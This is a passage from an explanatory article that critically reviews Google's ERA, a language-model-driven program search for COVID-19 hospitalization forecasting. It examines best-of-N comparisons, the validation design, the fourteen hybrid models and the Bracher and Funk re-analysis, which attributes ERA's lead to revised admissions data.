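Other programs combine methods differently. One averages the forecasts of a model trained on recent data and one trained on a longer history, so that it can respond to recent changes while still using data from earlier waves. Another turns the reproduction number into simpler inputs, such as differences and ratios between recent weeks, and passes them to a machine-learning model.

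Google has published ERA's best programs and an interactive view of one search tree for each task. The view shows how each program differs from its parent, with a short summary by a language model. A referee who examined the COVID-19 tree saw signs of a healthy search, with some branches growing deeper and others ending early.

The programs in the zebrafish search also predict future values from recent ones, so that search gives an idea of which edits produce a sudden gain. Program 43 added a component that looks for patterns across recent time steps. Program 242 added the rate at which activity was changing, much like the week-to-week differences in the COVID-19 program. Program 390 made parts of the model larger. The run's best program was number 775. None of these edits would surprise a specialist, and much of ERA's advantage seems to come from trying many edits and keeping the ones that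 work.

### Comparison with independent attempts

The tree search might be unnecessary if its benefit comes only from trying many programs. A simpler method, best-of-N, asks a language model for N programs, each written without the code or score of any earlier one, and keeps the best. A referee asked for a comparison of the two methods at equal cost, arguing that the more complicated system would be hard to justify if it were only marginally better.

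The *Nature* version compares the two methods with five language models. The figures below are WIS values for a disease-forecasting task.

| Language model | Best-of-N | ERA | Reduction with ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 | 12.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 | 8.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 | 21.3% |

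ERA did better with all five models, but the gains vary greatly. Each figure is the best of three runs, and Aygün and colleagues put the typical variation between runs at around one point. Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain of 0.47 could therefore easily be due to chance. GPT-5's results varied more than the others', so its gain of 3.49 is uncertain too. The gains for the two Gemini models and Mistral Medium are much larger than the usual variation.

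The paper is inconsistent about how many programs each method produced. The table note gives N as 1,000 and the main text refers to 1,000 attempts, but the Methods give 128 search nodes for ERA. ERA's win is more impressive if it produced 128 programs and best-of-N produced 1,000 than if both produced 128, because ERA would have won with about an eighth of the attempts.

The comparison is also weaker evidence about COVID-19 than its place in the paper suggests. It appears at the end of the COVID-19 results, but the Methods section describes the task as flu forecasting, which may be why the scores are so much higher than the 26 reported for COVID-19.

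More importantly, these are validation scores, which both methods were meant to lower. They show that ERA is usually better at finding programs that do well on a given set of weeks. A program may do well because it captures how an epidemic develops or because it fits the peculiarities of those weeks, and only forecasts for other weeks can show which.

The language model mattered at least as much as the search method. Best-of-N with GPT-5 scored 78.04, well ahead of ERA with Gemini 2.5 Flash at 93.07. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote all the COVID-19 programs in the paper, ranked last of the five models with either method. A stronger model might therefore have found better COVID-19 programs with the same search.

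Tree search may also help stronger models less. On the paper's cell-biology task, independent attempts with GPT-5 scored slightly better than ERA (0.674 against 0.667). The paper predicts that this will happen on more tasks as models improve, but that tree search will remain useful for difficult ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a counterexample for now, since it was the newest Google model in the comparison and gained the most from the search.

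## Testing on a past season: the 2024–25 comparison

Google tested ERA by going back to the start of the 2024–25 season and moving through it in two-week steps. At each step, ERA ran a new search, chose a program by its score on six weekly rounds, and used it to forecast the rounds that followed. These forecasts make up Google Retrospective.

The design has two weaknesses. The scores ERA used to choose a program may have included outcomes from the test weeks, and the admissions data included corrections that hospitals made after the real forecasters had submitted their forecasts.

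### Fourteen searches

Google ran a search for each of 14 windows. In each window, the training data start on August 8, 2020, and end just before six validation dates, which are followed by three test dates. Each later window moves the validation and test dates forward by two weeks and adds two weeks of training data.

The fourth window covers the winter holidays, when ERA's lead over the ensemble was largest:

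| Stage | Reference dates | Weeks covered (by last day) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | – | August 8, 2020 to November 9, 2024 |
| Validation | November 16, 23 and 30, December 7, 14 and 21 | November 16 to January 11 |
| Test | December 28, January 4 and 11 | December 28 to February 1 |

The covered weeks run past the last reference date because each forecast extends up to three weeks ahead. Google numbers the horizons 1 to 4 instead of 0 to 3 in its table of splits, but the paper describes the same four weeks, the current one and the next three.

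In this window, the search went as follows:

1. ERA wrote programs that could learn from 223 weekly figures for each jurisdiction.
2. Google's code scored every program on the six validation dates. With four horizons and 52 jurisdictions, that is 1,248 forecasts per program.
3. The program with the lowest average WIS forecast the test dates, which comes to 624 forecasts.

For the last step, a program also needs the admissions reported since November 9, because most forecasting methods start from the latest figures. Bracher and Funk assume in their re-analysis that the program had data up to the week before each reference date, as a real forecaster would have.

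Neighboring windows share a test date. December 28, for example, is the last test date of the third window and the first of the fourth. One of the paper's captions describes the selected programs as forecasting "the next two weeks", so each program probably supplied two rounds of forecasts before the next one replaced it.

Together, the windows cover 29 reference dates from November 16, 2024 to May 31, 2025. The hub's first round that season was November 23, so ERA and the ensemble can both have forecasts for only 28 of those dates. With 52 jurisdictions, that would be 1,456 combinations of date and jurisdiction, slightly more than the 1,430 in the re-analysis.

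Google Retrospective is therefore a procedure that produces a new program for each window. Its average WIS of 26 comes from the whole series of programs, so a health department could not download one and expect the same result. It would have to repeat the search every two weeks. The results also don't show how long a program stays accurate, because ERA replaced each one so soon.

The prompts for these searches did not describe existing forecasting methods, so the season result measures what ERA could do with only the task, the data and the score. Google separately tested ERA with ideas from other teams' models, over a much shorter period.

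### Rolling or fixed validation

Google could instead have chosen one program before the season and kept it until the end. That would have needed one search rather than 14, and experts could have checked the program before anyone relied on it. The results would also have been easier to interpret, because they would all have come from one model that other people could run.

The rolling design is closer to how forecasting teams work, since many adjust their models during a season. It also allows the program to change as the epidemic changes. A program chosen in November might forecast a winter rise well and a spring decline badly, but the rolling design replaces it long before spring.

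Rolling validation is still slow to adjust to a change in trend. Suppose admissions in a state rise by 10% a week throughout the validation period, from 100 to 110 in one of those weeks. A program that projects the recent growth forecasts 110 and has no error, while a flat forecast of 100 is off by 10, so ERA selects the first program. Admissions then peak at 200 and fall to 180. That program forecasts 220 and is off by 40, while a flat forecast of 200 is off by 20. ERA can correct the choice only in later windows, whose validation weeks include the decline.

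### Six weeks or longer

A short validation period favors programs that suit current conditions. If a new variant or a change in hospital reporting alters the pattern of hospitalizations, scores from the previous winter may be a poor guide to accuracy over the next two weeks. The validation data also has to be held out of training, so a longer validation period would leave the programs with less of the recent data to learn from.

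But the 1,248 forecasts in six rounds provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. Because the rounds overlap, they cover only nine different weeks. Those weeks usually belong to a single phase of a single wave, and hospitalizations tend to rise and fall together across states. A program can score well in all nine weeks because it matches that phase, as in the example of the program that projects growth.

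A validation period that included a full rise and fall in hospitalizations would test programs under more varied conditions, but it would have to be several months long, and its older weeks might count too much. Google could also have combined six recent weeks with the same weeks from earlier winters. Aygün and colleagues do not compare validation periods of different lengths for the COVID-19 task, so their result does not show whether six weeks was a good choice.

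One unusual round can also affect several selections. December 28 is a validation date in the fifth, sixth and seventh windows. Errors were very large in that round, and the validation score is a plain average measured in admissions, so the round disproportionately influenced which programs ERA used from January 11 to late February.

### One run or the best of several

Repeating a search can produce a different program, so Google ran several searches (replicates) for the same window and kept the one with the best validation score.

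This procedure is fair as long as the test scores play no part in the choice. Suppose three replicates have validation scores of 30, 31 and 33 and later get test scores of 27, 25 and 29. The correct result to report is 27, from the replicate with the lowest validation score. Reporting 25 would mean using the test scores to choose the replicate. Aygün and colleagues report that they selected on the validation dates.

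Taking the best replicate has much the same effect as running a longer search. This choice makes the result harder to reproduce for someone who can run the search only once per window, and a single run could do better or worse than the published record. Combining the replicates' forecasts instead would avoid depending on one program. Bracher and Funk note that Google switched to an ensemble of models for its later real-time system.

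### Which rival teams qualified

The comparison includes models that made state-level forecasts and covered at least 75% of the season and the horizons. Google also excluded five models from one team because they did not forecast every horizon.

A rule like this is necessary because a plain average favors teams that skip difficult weeks. Teams can still benefit from skipping weeks under the 75% rule. If a team had skipped December 28 and matched the ensemble's score in every other round, its average would have been about 27.5 instead of 29.1, making it look 6% better. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between ERA and the ensemble, since both have forecasts for every round.

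The rule probably leaves no more than the nine outside models that met the looser 60% threshold in the NFIDD scoring. It excludes Google's own live entry and the two models with short records that did better than the ensemble in that scoring. Google Retrospective therefore ranked first among regular participants, which doesn't show that ERA beat every model in the weeks when that model took part.

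All of these teams also had to submit forecasts every week before a deadline, with whatever data and staff they had, and a missed round or faulty submission could hurt their record. Google produced ERA's forecasts after the season, when it could rerun a failed search, so ERA faced no such risk.

### The result for the season

Google Retrospective had the lowest average WIS of all the models in the comparison, at 25.9 admissions per forecast. The CDC ensemble's average was 29.1.

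The lead varied over the season. In the table below, the first two rows and the last row come from the published scores. The third row is calculated from those scores, assuming 28 equally weighted rounds.

| Rounds | ERA | CDC ensemble | ERA's error compared with the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole season | 25.9 | 29.1 | 11% lower |
| December 28, 2024 | 49 | 73 | 33% lower |
| All other rounds | 25.0 | 27.5 | 9% lower |
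| April 5, 12 and 19, 2025 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12% higher |

Without the December 28 round, ERA would still have led by about 9%, so that round contributed a lot for a single week but does not explain most of the lead. It was also an unusual test, because holidays disrupt hospital reporting between Christmas and New Year. Bracher and Funk treat the size of that week's gain as a first sign that ERA had better data than the ensemble.

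ERA did worse than the ensemble in the three April rounds, by about 1.5 points in each. These losses hardly affect the season average because there were fewer admissions by then and errors were smaller. On December 28, by comparison, ERA did better than the ensemble by 24 points. A reader who cares about relative accuracy in every week would give the April rounds more weight than the average does.

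The eleventh window of Google Retrospective has the same validation and test dates as Google's experiments with other teams' ideas. On those dates, the best model from the experiments, in which ERA had more guidance, beat the ensemble with a WIS of 11.6, while the version of ERA that produced the season-long record had a WIS of 14.4 and did not beat the ensemble.

Aygün and colleagues say the lower WIS comes from better accuracy "across diverse temporal regimes", meaning different phases of the epidemic. The figures only partly support this. ERA did better than the ensemble over the whole season, including outside the holiday round, but did worse in a calm period in spring.

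### States and replicates

ERA had a lower average WIS than the ensemble in a majority of the 52 jurisdictions. The paper shows them in a chart but does not give the count in the text, so the majority could be as small as 27. A count that low would suggest that a few places with large gains contributed much of the lead. The advantage would look more general with a higher count, although the states' results are not independent.

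The paper also maps ERA's average error by state, but because the error is in admissions, the map largely reflects population.

The evidence for the replicates is again a set of plots, which show the average WIS by reference date for every replicate in every window. Aygün and colleagues describe the trends as consistent and take them as a sign that the method is robust. Some of that consistency is expected whatever the quality of the programs, since every replicate faces the same easy and difficult weeks. The differences between replicates within a week are what matter for the 11% result. If these are typically three points or more, the choice of replicate could matter as much as the difference between ERA and the ensemble.

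In the *Peer Review File*, one referee asked for multiple runs with statistical analysis across the paper's experiments. The COVID-19 comparison has multiple runs, but Google gives no confidence interval for the season-long gain. Calculating one would not be simple, because consecutive rounds share three of their four target weeks. The 28 rounds therefore cover only 31 different weeks, all from one season. Resampling whole blocks of neighboring weeks would give a rough interval, but it would probably be wide because one round accounts for 28% of the gain.

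### What the split by date prevents

Google's split between validation and test rounds stops ERA from choosing the program that does best on the test rounds. Among 2,000 programs, some would fit any three rounds well by luck. A program that scored well in validation by luck should lose that advantage on the test rounds.

However, the split separates the reference dates and not the weeks that the forecasts cover. In the fourth window, the validation forecasts extend to January 11, while the test starts with the week ending December 28. A real forecaster preparing the December 28 round had admissions only through December 21. These validation outcomes were still in the future:

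| Validation date | Weeks not yet known |
|---|---|
| December 7 | December 28 |
| December 14 | December 28, January 4 |
| December 21 | December 28, January 4, January 11 |

That is 6 of the 24 combinations of validation date and horizon. Half of the test forecasts (6 of 12 combinations) are for those same three weeks and were due before the outcomes were known. The other windows have the same overlap. Aygün and colleagues list all four horizons for the validation dates and do not mention leaving any out. If they scored all four, ERA could favor programs that happened to do well in weeks that were also part of the test.

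The effect may be small, because three quarters of the validation score came from weeks whose data a real forecaster would have had. Google could avoid the problem by dropping the six combinations or ending the validation period three weeks earlier. Repeating the selection without the six combinations would show how much they mattered.

Splitting the data by date also doesn't prevent hindsight from affecting the test's design. Google planned and ran the test when the outcomes were already available, so it could have changed the length of the validation period, the number of replicates or the rule for including rival models after seeing a disappointing result. There is no evidence that Google did this, and it had fixed the search settings on unrelated practice tasks. Publishing a plan before the season would have ruled out such changes.

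The more serious problem is the version of the data. Aygün and colleagues say in their Methods that they used admissions as they stood on May 1, 2025, ignoring differences from what was available on each forecast date. For the January 4 round, a program could therefore see December admissions with about four months of corrections. The teams in the hub had only the early reports. (The last test forecasts run to June 21, so their outcomes must come from a later version.)

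Correct dates do not prevent this problem, because a December figure keeps its December date even after a hospital revises it. Ray warned in 2022 that training an ensemble on revised data can give it a substantial advantage, and that its score then does not reliably show how it would have performed in real time. Bracher and Funk attribute virtually all of ERA's 11% gain to such revisions.

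## Choosing among many models: the fourteen that beat the ensemble

For the season-long test, Google gave ERA only the task, the data and the score. Google also had ERA build 50 models from descriptions of existing forecasting methods or new ideas. Aygün and colleagues report that fourteen of these beat the CDC ensemble.

Google arrived at fourteen by scoring all 50 models on the same three weekly rounds and counting those that did better than the ensemble. In the season test, it instead chose one program for each window by its validation score and reported how that program did. A count like this can include models that were just lucky, and a health department couldn't tell from it which model to use.

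### Eight rebuilt hub models

Google started with models that outside teams had submitted to the hub. It left out two that combined other teams' forecasts, one that relied entirely on other data, and five, all from one team, that did not cover every horizon. For each of the remaining eight, Google added the team's public description to ERA's prompt, with "Use a" or "Use an" in front. Some of these descriptions are only a sentence or two long.

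Six of the eight rebuilt models scored better than the originals. The two exceptions were JHU_CSSE-CSSE_Ensemble and OHT_JHU-nbxd, whose original versions used data that ERA did not have.

The comparison gives ERA an advantage. Each rebuilt model is the best of about 2,000 programs, chosen by their performance on the six rounds just before the test, while the original teams had to forecast in real time. ERA also changed some of the methods. Its version of CMU-climate_baseline, which forecasts from past years' admissions, adds a setting that pulls the forecasts toward zero. That would lower the error whenever admissions are below those of past years, even if the method itself is no better.

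### Recombination

Eight models form 28 pairs, and Google made a hybrid of each pair:

1. It took the best program from each of the two searches, judged by validation score.
2. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the two programs and explained how their main principles differed.
3. Google added this explanation to ERA's prompt, with an instruction in capital letters to create a hybrid that is "truly wonderful" and scores higher than either parent.
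4. ERA ran a new search.

The result is a new program with its own way of forecasting. An ensemble of the two parents would only combine their finished forecasts.

In the preprint, 11 of 28 hybrids beat both parents. The revised paper gives 26 hybrids in its results but 28 in its Methods, and does not explain the difference. The supplement lists 28, one for each pair.

Eleven is not much more than repeated searching alone might produce. If each hybrid came from just one more search, no better on average than the searches that produced its parents, it would have the best score of the three a third of the time, or in about nine of the 28 pairs.

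### Ideas from other AI systems

Google took further ideas from two of its AI products. Gemini Deep Research searches the web and writes reports, and AI co-scientist proposes and refines research hypotheses. The supplement lists ten models based on Deep Research ideas and four based on co-scientist ideas.

Some of the ideas needed data that ERA's programs could not get, and two of the programs written for such ideas did not beat the ensemble. One was for an idea that called for genomic and wastewater data, and it makes mock data requests. The other simulates the behavioral data it needs.

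The two Deep Research models that beat the ensemble use only admissions data. CounterfactualSimulation starts with a median forecast, applies random shocks, such as a new variant, in thousands of simulated futures, and takes its quantiles from the results. RegimeSwitchingDetection checks the data for sudden changes and retrains when it finds one.

Google's own experts found that the successful co-scientist model, CO-SCIENTIST-STGNN-AgACI, was an autoregressive model built with LightGBM, a standard library for gradient boosting. The preprint describes it as a complex neural network that models how states influence one another, but the experts, who checked whether each program followed its instructions, marked it "Does not follow". All four co-scientist programs ended up relying on LightGBM, so this model's success is not evidence for the neural network design.

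The supplement's list gives these totals:

| Source of the model | Models | Beat the ensemble | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombination | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Deep Research | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Replication of a hub model | 8 | 1 | 13% |
| AI co-scientist | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| **Total** | **50** | **14** | **28%** |

Hybrids did better than replications, but the samples are small. If recombining models made no difference, a gap at least this large in the hybrids' favor would still occur by chance about one time in five.

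### The test in April 2025

All 50 models forecast the rounds of April 5, 12 and 19, 2025. Each round covered four horizons and 52 jurisdictions, so each model made 624 forecasts. Because the rounds overlap, the forecasts cover only six different weeks, from the one ending April 5 to the one ending May 10.

Aygün and colleagues give three of the average scores in the supplement:

| Model | Average WIS | Compared with the ensemble |
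|---|---|---|
| Best hybrid (CEPH-Rtrend_covid with CMU-climate_baseline) | 11.63 | 9% lower |
| CDC ensemble | 12.85 | – |
| Google Retrospective | 14.39 | 12% higher |

The best hybrid's lead is 1.22 admissions per forecast. Nine of ERA's models scored worse than the hub's flat baseline.

Google Retrospective scored worse than the ensemble in this comparison, so the paper's two claims concern different models. None of the fourteen models has a published score for the whole season.

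The CDC notes that individual models can beat an ensemble, especially one that combines only a few models. But *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) points out that nobody can know in advance which model will do best.

### What each parent contributes

In the best hybrid, CEPH-Rtrend_covid estimates how fast the virus is spreading. It smooths the weekly admissions, converts them to daily values, and estimates a range of plausible reproduction numbers. It then projects admissions, adjusting the reproduction number for the current level of admissions.

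CMU-climate_baseline provides the historical component, using data from the seven weeks around the target week in past years. It calculates one set of quantiles from the state's own data and another from all the states' data together, then averages the two.

Suppose a state last reported 40 admissions, and the estimated spread implies a fall of 10% a week. The projection for four weeks later is 26. If admissions at that time of year have usually been between 15 and 45, the historical data support the projection and suggest how wide the interval should be. If they have usually been between 60 and 100, the two parent methods conflict, and the forecast depends on how the program weights them. Google's experts confirmed that the hybrid follows both methods, but they didn't explain the weighting in their notes.

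On its own, the climatological model was the least accurate regular entry of the 2024–25 season. It can still be useful in a hybrid, because it may give a sensible range even when its median is poor. It should help most when the current year resembles earlier ones and could make the forecasts worse if a wave came at an unusual time, but three rounds in one spring cannot test both situations.

Another successful hybrid combines CEPH-Rtrend_covid with UMass-ar6_pooled, the autoregressive model that works with the fourth root of admissions. The program simulates outcomes from a bell-shaped distribution on the fourth-root scale, then converts them back to admissions. For example, a forecast of 81 admissions has a fourth root of 3. If 90% of the simulated values lie between 2.8 and 3.2, the interval is 61 to 105 admissions. It extends 20 below the forecast and 24 above, which makes sense because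 an epidemic can grow by more than it can shrink.

### Google's explanation for the hybrids' success

In their preprint, Aygün and colleagues give two reasons why the hybrids did well. One is that historical averages and recent trends make a strong foundation. As evidence, they note that CMU-climate_baseline and UMass-ar6_pooled are the most frequent parents of the successful hybrids.

Each parent was part of seven hybrids. The supplement's chart of test scores suggests that the two leading parents are ahead by very little: they each appear in four of the ten hybrids that beat the ensemble, and three other parents appear in three each. The pattern is clearer among the parents that appear least. Two neural networks, UM-DeepOutbreak and OHT_JHU-nbxd, appear in none and one of the ten, respectively. Simple parents seem to have worked better than complicated ones, at least with so little data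 to learn from.

The other reason is that the best hybrids join different types of model, but so do nearly all of the 28 pairs, including most of the 18 that failed to beat the ensemble. One of those 18 combined two very different models, the epidemiological CEPH-Rtrend_covid and the neural network UM-DeepOutbreak.

The preprint also says that in the hybrid of UMass-gbqr and CMU-climate_baseline, the seasonal model provides a stable foundation, so the machine-learning model can capture short-term changes. According to the experts' notes, the program gives seasonal statistics to LightGBM as additional inputs, which LightGBM may use heavily or hardly at all. Removing those inputs and scoring the program again would show how much they matter. Google ran this kind of test on its best cell-biology program and confirmed that a borrowed step was essential, but it reports no such test for the COVID-19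 hybrids.

The explanations are still plausible. In *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting*, a University of Virginia forecaster considers the hybrids more than trivial optimizations because they draw on very different modeling traditions. The forecaster is more reserved about the scores, having seen models that looked strong on past data fail in real time.

### How many models could win by luck

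A calculation shows why fourteen winners out of 50 may mean little. Suppose all 50 models are 5% worse than the ensemble over the long run, and luck shifts each model's relative score in any three rounds with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points.

A model then needs at least 5 points of good luck to beat the ensemble, which happens 27% of the time, so on average 13 of the 50 models would beat it. If the models' luck were independent, the best would typically appear about 13% better than the ensemble. Google found fourteen models that beat the ensemble, and the best was 9% better.

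The models' luck is unlikely to be independent. They all learned from the same data, and the same language model wrote them. Suppose half of the variance in luck is common to all 50 models:

| Common luck in the three rounds | Models that beat the ensemble |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation better than average | About 27 |
| Average | About 9 |
| One standard deviation worse than average | 1 or 2 |

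The same 50 models could therefore include 27 that beat the ensemble in one month and almost none that beat it in another. The fourteen models that beat the ensemble are far weaker evidence than fourteen independent successes would be.

The 5% and 8 points are invented, and ERA's models certainly differ in quality, but large swings over three rounds do happen. Google Retrospective, for example, beat the ensemble over the season but was 12% worse than it in these rounds.

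Chance also affects the search itself. In the *Peer Review File*, Google reports variation of around 5% between repeated runs, apparently for the cell-biology task. If the COVID-19 searches vary as much, a rerun could put some of the fourteen behind the ensemble and some of the other 36 ahead of it.

### The advantage of narrow intervals in quiet weeks

April was a quiet part of the season, and the best hybrid had much narrower intervals than the ensemble. A referee described the hybrid's forecasts as apparently linear but very effective, and Google Retrospective's as relatively flat.

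Interval width alone could account for a lead of this size. Imagine two bell-shaped forecasts with the same median, one with a standard deviation of 10 admissions and the other with 17.7. Their expected scores depend on how much the outcomes vary around that median:

| Standard deviation of the outcomes | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (quiet period) | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 20 (volatile period) | 12.2 | 11.3 |

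The narrow forecast scores 9.5% better in the quiet period, the same as the best hybrid's lead over the ensemble, and about 8% worse in the volatile period. An ensemble whose forecasts are wide enough to cover a sudden wave will look too cautious in any month without one.

This doesn't rule out that the hybrid's medians were better than the ensemble's. Separate scores for interval width and for misses would help settle that.

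### What the validation scores add

The best evidence against pure luck is that the hybrid that came first in the test had come second in the validation period, the six rounds from February 22 to March 29. If test scores were only noise, a model ranked that high in validation would be unlikely to come first out of 50.

The hybrid of CMU-climate_baseline and UMass-ar6_pooled appears to have come first in validation. Google would have chosen it if it had followed the rule from its season test, and it too seems to have beaten the ensemble in April. This result is more modest than fourteen models beating the ensemble, but it is more useful because a health department could have chosen the same model in advance.

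About 30 of ERA's models appear ahead of the ensemble in the supplement's validation chart, roughly twice as many as in the test. Some decline from validation to test is normal, since ERA had searched for programs that did well in the validation rounds.

The two periods also overlap, as they do in the season test. If Google scored every horizon, the weeks ending April 5, 12 and 19 count in both, and a model that happened to suit those weeks would rank well in both periods.

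Testing the fourteen models on later rounds would be a much stronger check. It would take little computing, because it needs no new searches and an average COVID-19 program runs in about a minute. Google's season test already continued to the round of May 31, and Google has published its best programs, so other researchers could extend the comparison through the summer and the following winter.

### Outcomes after the data cutoff

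Aygün and colleagues say they used the data available on May 1, 2025. But three of the 12 combinations of reference date and horizon are for weeks that had not ended by then:

| Reference date | Horizon | Week ending |
|---|---|---|
| April 12 | 3 | May 3 |
| April 19 | 2 | May 3 |
| April 19 | 3 | May 10 |

That is 156 of the 624 forecasts, or a quarter of the test. If Google scored all four horizons, as the paper states, it must have taken these outcomes from a later data set, which the Methods do not identify. The time axis on the supplement's plots of forecasts and observed admissions runs to May 17, which also suggests that Google had later figures.

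Taking the outcomes from a later source need not favor ERA's models or the ensemble, provided that Google scored both against the same figures. A bigger concern, as in the season test, is that ERA's programs forecast from data that included later corrections, which the hub's teams did not have.

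## Checking for hindsight in the data

A fair test on a past season has to use each admissions figure as it stood on the day of the forecast. Google's test used figures that hospitals had since corrected, and Bracher and Funk attribute virtually all of ERA's 11% lead to this.

### Why the figures change

Some hospitals report late, so a state's first total can be too low. Hospitals also reclassify patients, which can raise or lower the total. A change to the total is called a data revision, and a copy of the data set as it stood on a particular date is called a vintage.

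Revisions were large in 2024–25. Bracher and Funk looked at the newest figure available for each state-week (one jurisdiction in one weekly round). That figure later changed by 1% or less in only 20% of state-weeks, and by more than a quarter in 18%. The largest change was 603 admissions. The holiday season is especially prone to revisions.

An error in the newest figure harms a forecast more than an error in an older one, because most forecasting methods start from the newest figure. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* says that revisions probably biased its forecasts and estimates of current trends downwards, but had less effect on its estimates of past trends.

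### A state that first reports 60 admissions

Suppose a state has had 100 admissions a week for some time. For the newest week, its hospitals first report 60, and late reports raise the figure to 100. The next week has 104 admissions.

A simple program uses the newest figure as its median forecast. Its 50% interval extends 10% above and below the median, and its 90% interval extends 30%. The table shows the program's forecasts from the early figure and the corrected one, scored like the earlier examples with two intervals.

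| | Program saw 60 | Program saw 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60 | 100 |
| 50% interval | 54–66 | 90–110 |
| 90% interval | 42–78 | 70–130 |
| Median: ½ × distance | 22 | 2 |
| 50% interval: ¼ × width | 3 | 5 |
| 50% interval: miss | 38 | 0 |
| 90% interval: 1/20 × width | 1.8 | 3 |
| 90% interval: miss | 26 | 0 |
| Sum | 90.8 | 10 |
| **WIS** (sum ÷ 2.5) | **36.3** | **4.0** |

The same program scores nine times worse with the early figure. Anyone who compared the two scores without knowing about the revision would think the second forecast came from a much better model.

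Programs that follow trends can do even worse. If admissions appear to fall from 100 to 60 in one week, a program that projects this 40% drop forward forecasts 36, 22, 13 and 8 admissions for the next four weeks. With the corrected figure of 100, it forecasts 100 for all four.

The ensemble offers limited protection here, because every team that relies on the hospital data gets the same figure of 60. Some teams may adjust it upward. For example, if first reports have averaged 80% of the final count in the past, a team can divide 60 by 0.8 and start from 75, which is closer to 100 but still well short of it.

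### Two advantages for ERA

The corrected data gave ERA's programs a better starting point for each forecast, as in the example. The corrections could also have influenced which programs ERA selected, because ERA scored them on corrected data too.

One program might use only the newest figure, while another averages the last three. If admissions rise from 80 to 90 to 100, the first program starts from 100 and the second from 90, so the first is likely to do better next week. If the series reads 100, 100 and 60 only because some reports are late, the first starts from 60 and the second from 87. A search on corrected data will tend to favor the first program because the newest figure in that data is nearly always correct, even though the second might be the better choice in real time.

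Hindsight in the data could also affect the width of the intervals. A forecaster working in real time has to allow for uncertainty about both where the epidemic is going and how many patients are already in hospital. ERA's programs could learn from data in which the patient counts were much less uncertain, so they could score well with narrower intervals than would be sensible in real time.

### What Bracher and Funk found

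ERA's large lead in the December 28 round (a mean WIS of 49 against 73) made Bracher and Funk suspicious, as did some of the plots in the *Nature* paper. In the plots for Washington DC and Puerto Rico, the ensemble's forecasts repeatedly fail to line up with the admissions just before them, as one would expect if the teams had started from different figures than those plotted.

Google supplied replication data on request, which made a direct check possible. Bracher and Funk first picked out the nine state-weeks in which the newest figure changed by the most admissions. The ensemble's mean WIS in these cases was 189, against 88 for ERA. Their share of ERA's total lead follows from the published averages:

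- lead in the nine state-weeks: 9 × (189 − 88) = 909
- lead in all 1,430 state-weeks: 1,430 × (29.1 − 25.9) = 4,576
- share: 909 ÷ 4,576 = 20%

The nine cases make up 0.6% of the state-weeks but produced a fifth of ERA's lead. The December 28 round produced 28% of the lead, though some of the nine cases may come from that round. Without the nine cases, ERA would still lead by about 9%, down from 11%.

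Bracher and Funk then grouped all the state-weeks by the size of the revision and calculated relative WIS for each group. A value below 1 means ERA did better than the ensemble. The first table groups the state-weeks by the percentage change in the newest figure.

| Change in the newest figure | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS | Relative WIS, this group and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 20% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
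| Over 1 to 5% | 21% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Over 5 to 10% | 20% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Over 10 to 25% | 22% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Over 25 to 380% | 18% | 0.69 | 0.89 |

The second table uses the change in the number of admissions.

| Change in the newest figure | Share of state-weeks | Relative WIS | Relative WIS, this group and those above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 27% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Over 1 to 5 | 21% | 0.95 | 0.98 |
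| Over 5 to 10 | 13% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Over 10 to 25 | 20% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Over 25 to 603 | 19% | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Where the early figure was almost right, ERA and the ensemble were level. Where it was badly wrong, ERA was far ahead.

The tables also allow a rough estimate of how much of ERA's lead came from the most heavily revised cases. In the first table, the last group must account for about 17% of the ensemble's total error, because 0.17 × 0.69 + 0.83 × 0.93 is 0.89. ERA's error in that group was 31% lower than the ensemble's, and that difference makes up about half of ERA's overall lead. The same calculation for the second table gives about three quarters.

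The two tables sort the cases differently, one by percentage change and the other by change in the number of admissions. Small states account for most of the large percentage changes, since going from four admissions to five is already a 25% increase, and large states account for most of the large changes in number. ERA has its biggest advantage in the last group of both tables, so state size is unlikely to explain this advantage.

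Economists have found a similar effect in financial forecasting. *Forecasting through the Rear-View Mirror* (2014) tested whether economic statistics can predict returns on US Treasury bonds. It found that a sizable share of the statistics' apparent predictive power came from later revisions to the data, which investors could not have used at the time.

### Google's side

Google disclosed its choice of data in the Methods section of the *Nature* paper, but the paper does not estimate how much that choice affected the result. Its introduction to the task describes forecasting from "lagged and noisy real-time data", which the season test did not use.

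Aygün and colleagues also argue, in the caption to a set of plots, that ERA's lower error comes from better predictions "rather than statistical artifacts or a bias toward low-constant values". Bracher and Funk quote the first part of this claim and reject it. The *Peer Review File* shows that Google was responding to a referee's question about low, flat forecasts. The plots are relevant to that question, but they can't rule out an advantage from revised data, because they show the corrected admissions, not the figures the teams had at the time.

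None of the published referee reports mentions data revisions. The paper does address leakage in its cell-biology comparison, where it does not count a method called scANVI as a competitor because scANVI uses the cell-type labels that also determine the score.

A forecaster at the University of Virginia had pointed to the problem in September 2025, soon after the preprint appeared. In the post *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting*, the forecaster warned that teams forecasting live have to work with reports that hospitals later complete or correct, and have to estimate values for states that did not report that week. The forecaster called the results intriguing, but said they needed to be tested live before anyone could call them a breakthrough.

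Bracher and Funk promised to link any reply from the original authors, and the August 6, 2026 version of their manuscript links none. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have published a reply or a correction. But it has tested a later version of ERA in real time. Bracher and Funk call that performance convincing and say their criticism does not cast doubt on the method itself.

### How strong the re-analysis is

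The re-analysis shows convincingly that ERA's lead was concentrated where the teams had bad data. The claim that revisions explain virtually all of that lead is harder to establish. In the three middle groups of the first table, ERA still had 5 to 10% lower error than the ensemble. Leaving out the most heavily revised group reduces the overall lead to 7% in the first table and 5% in the second.

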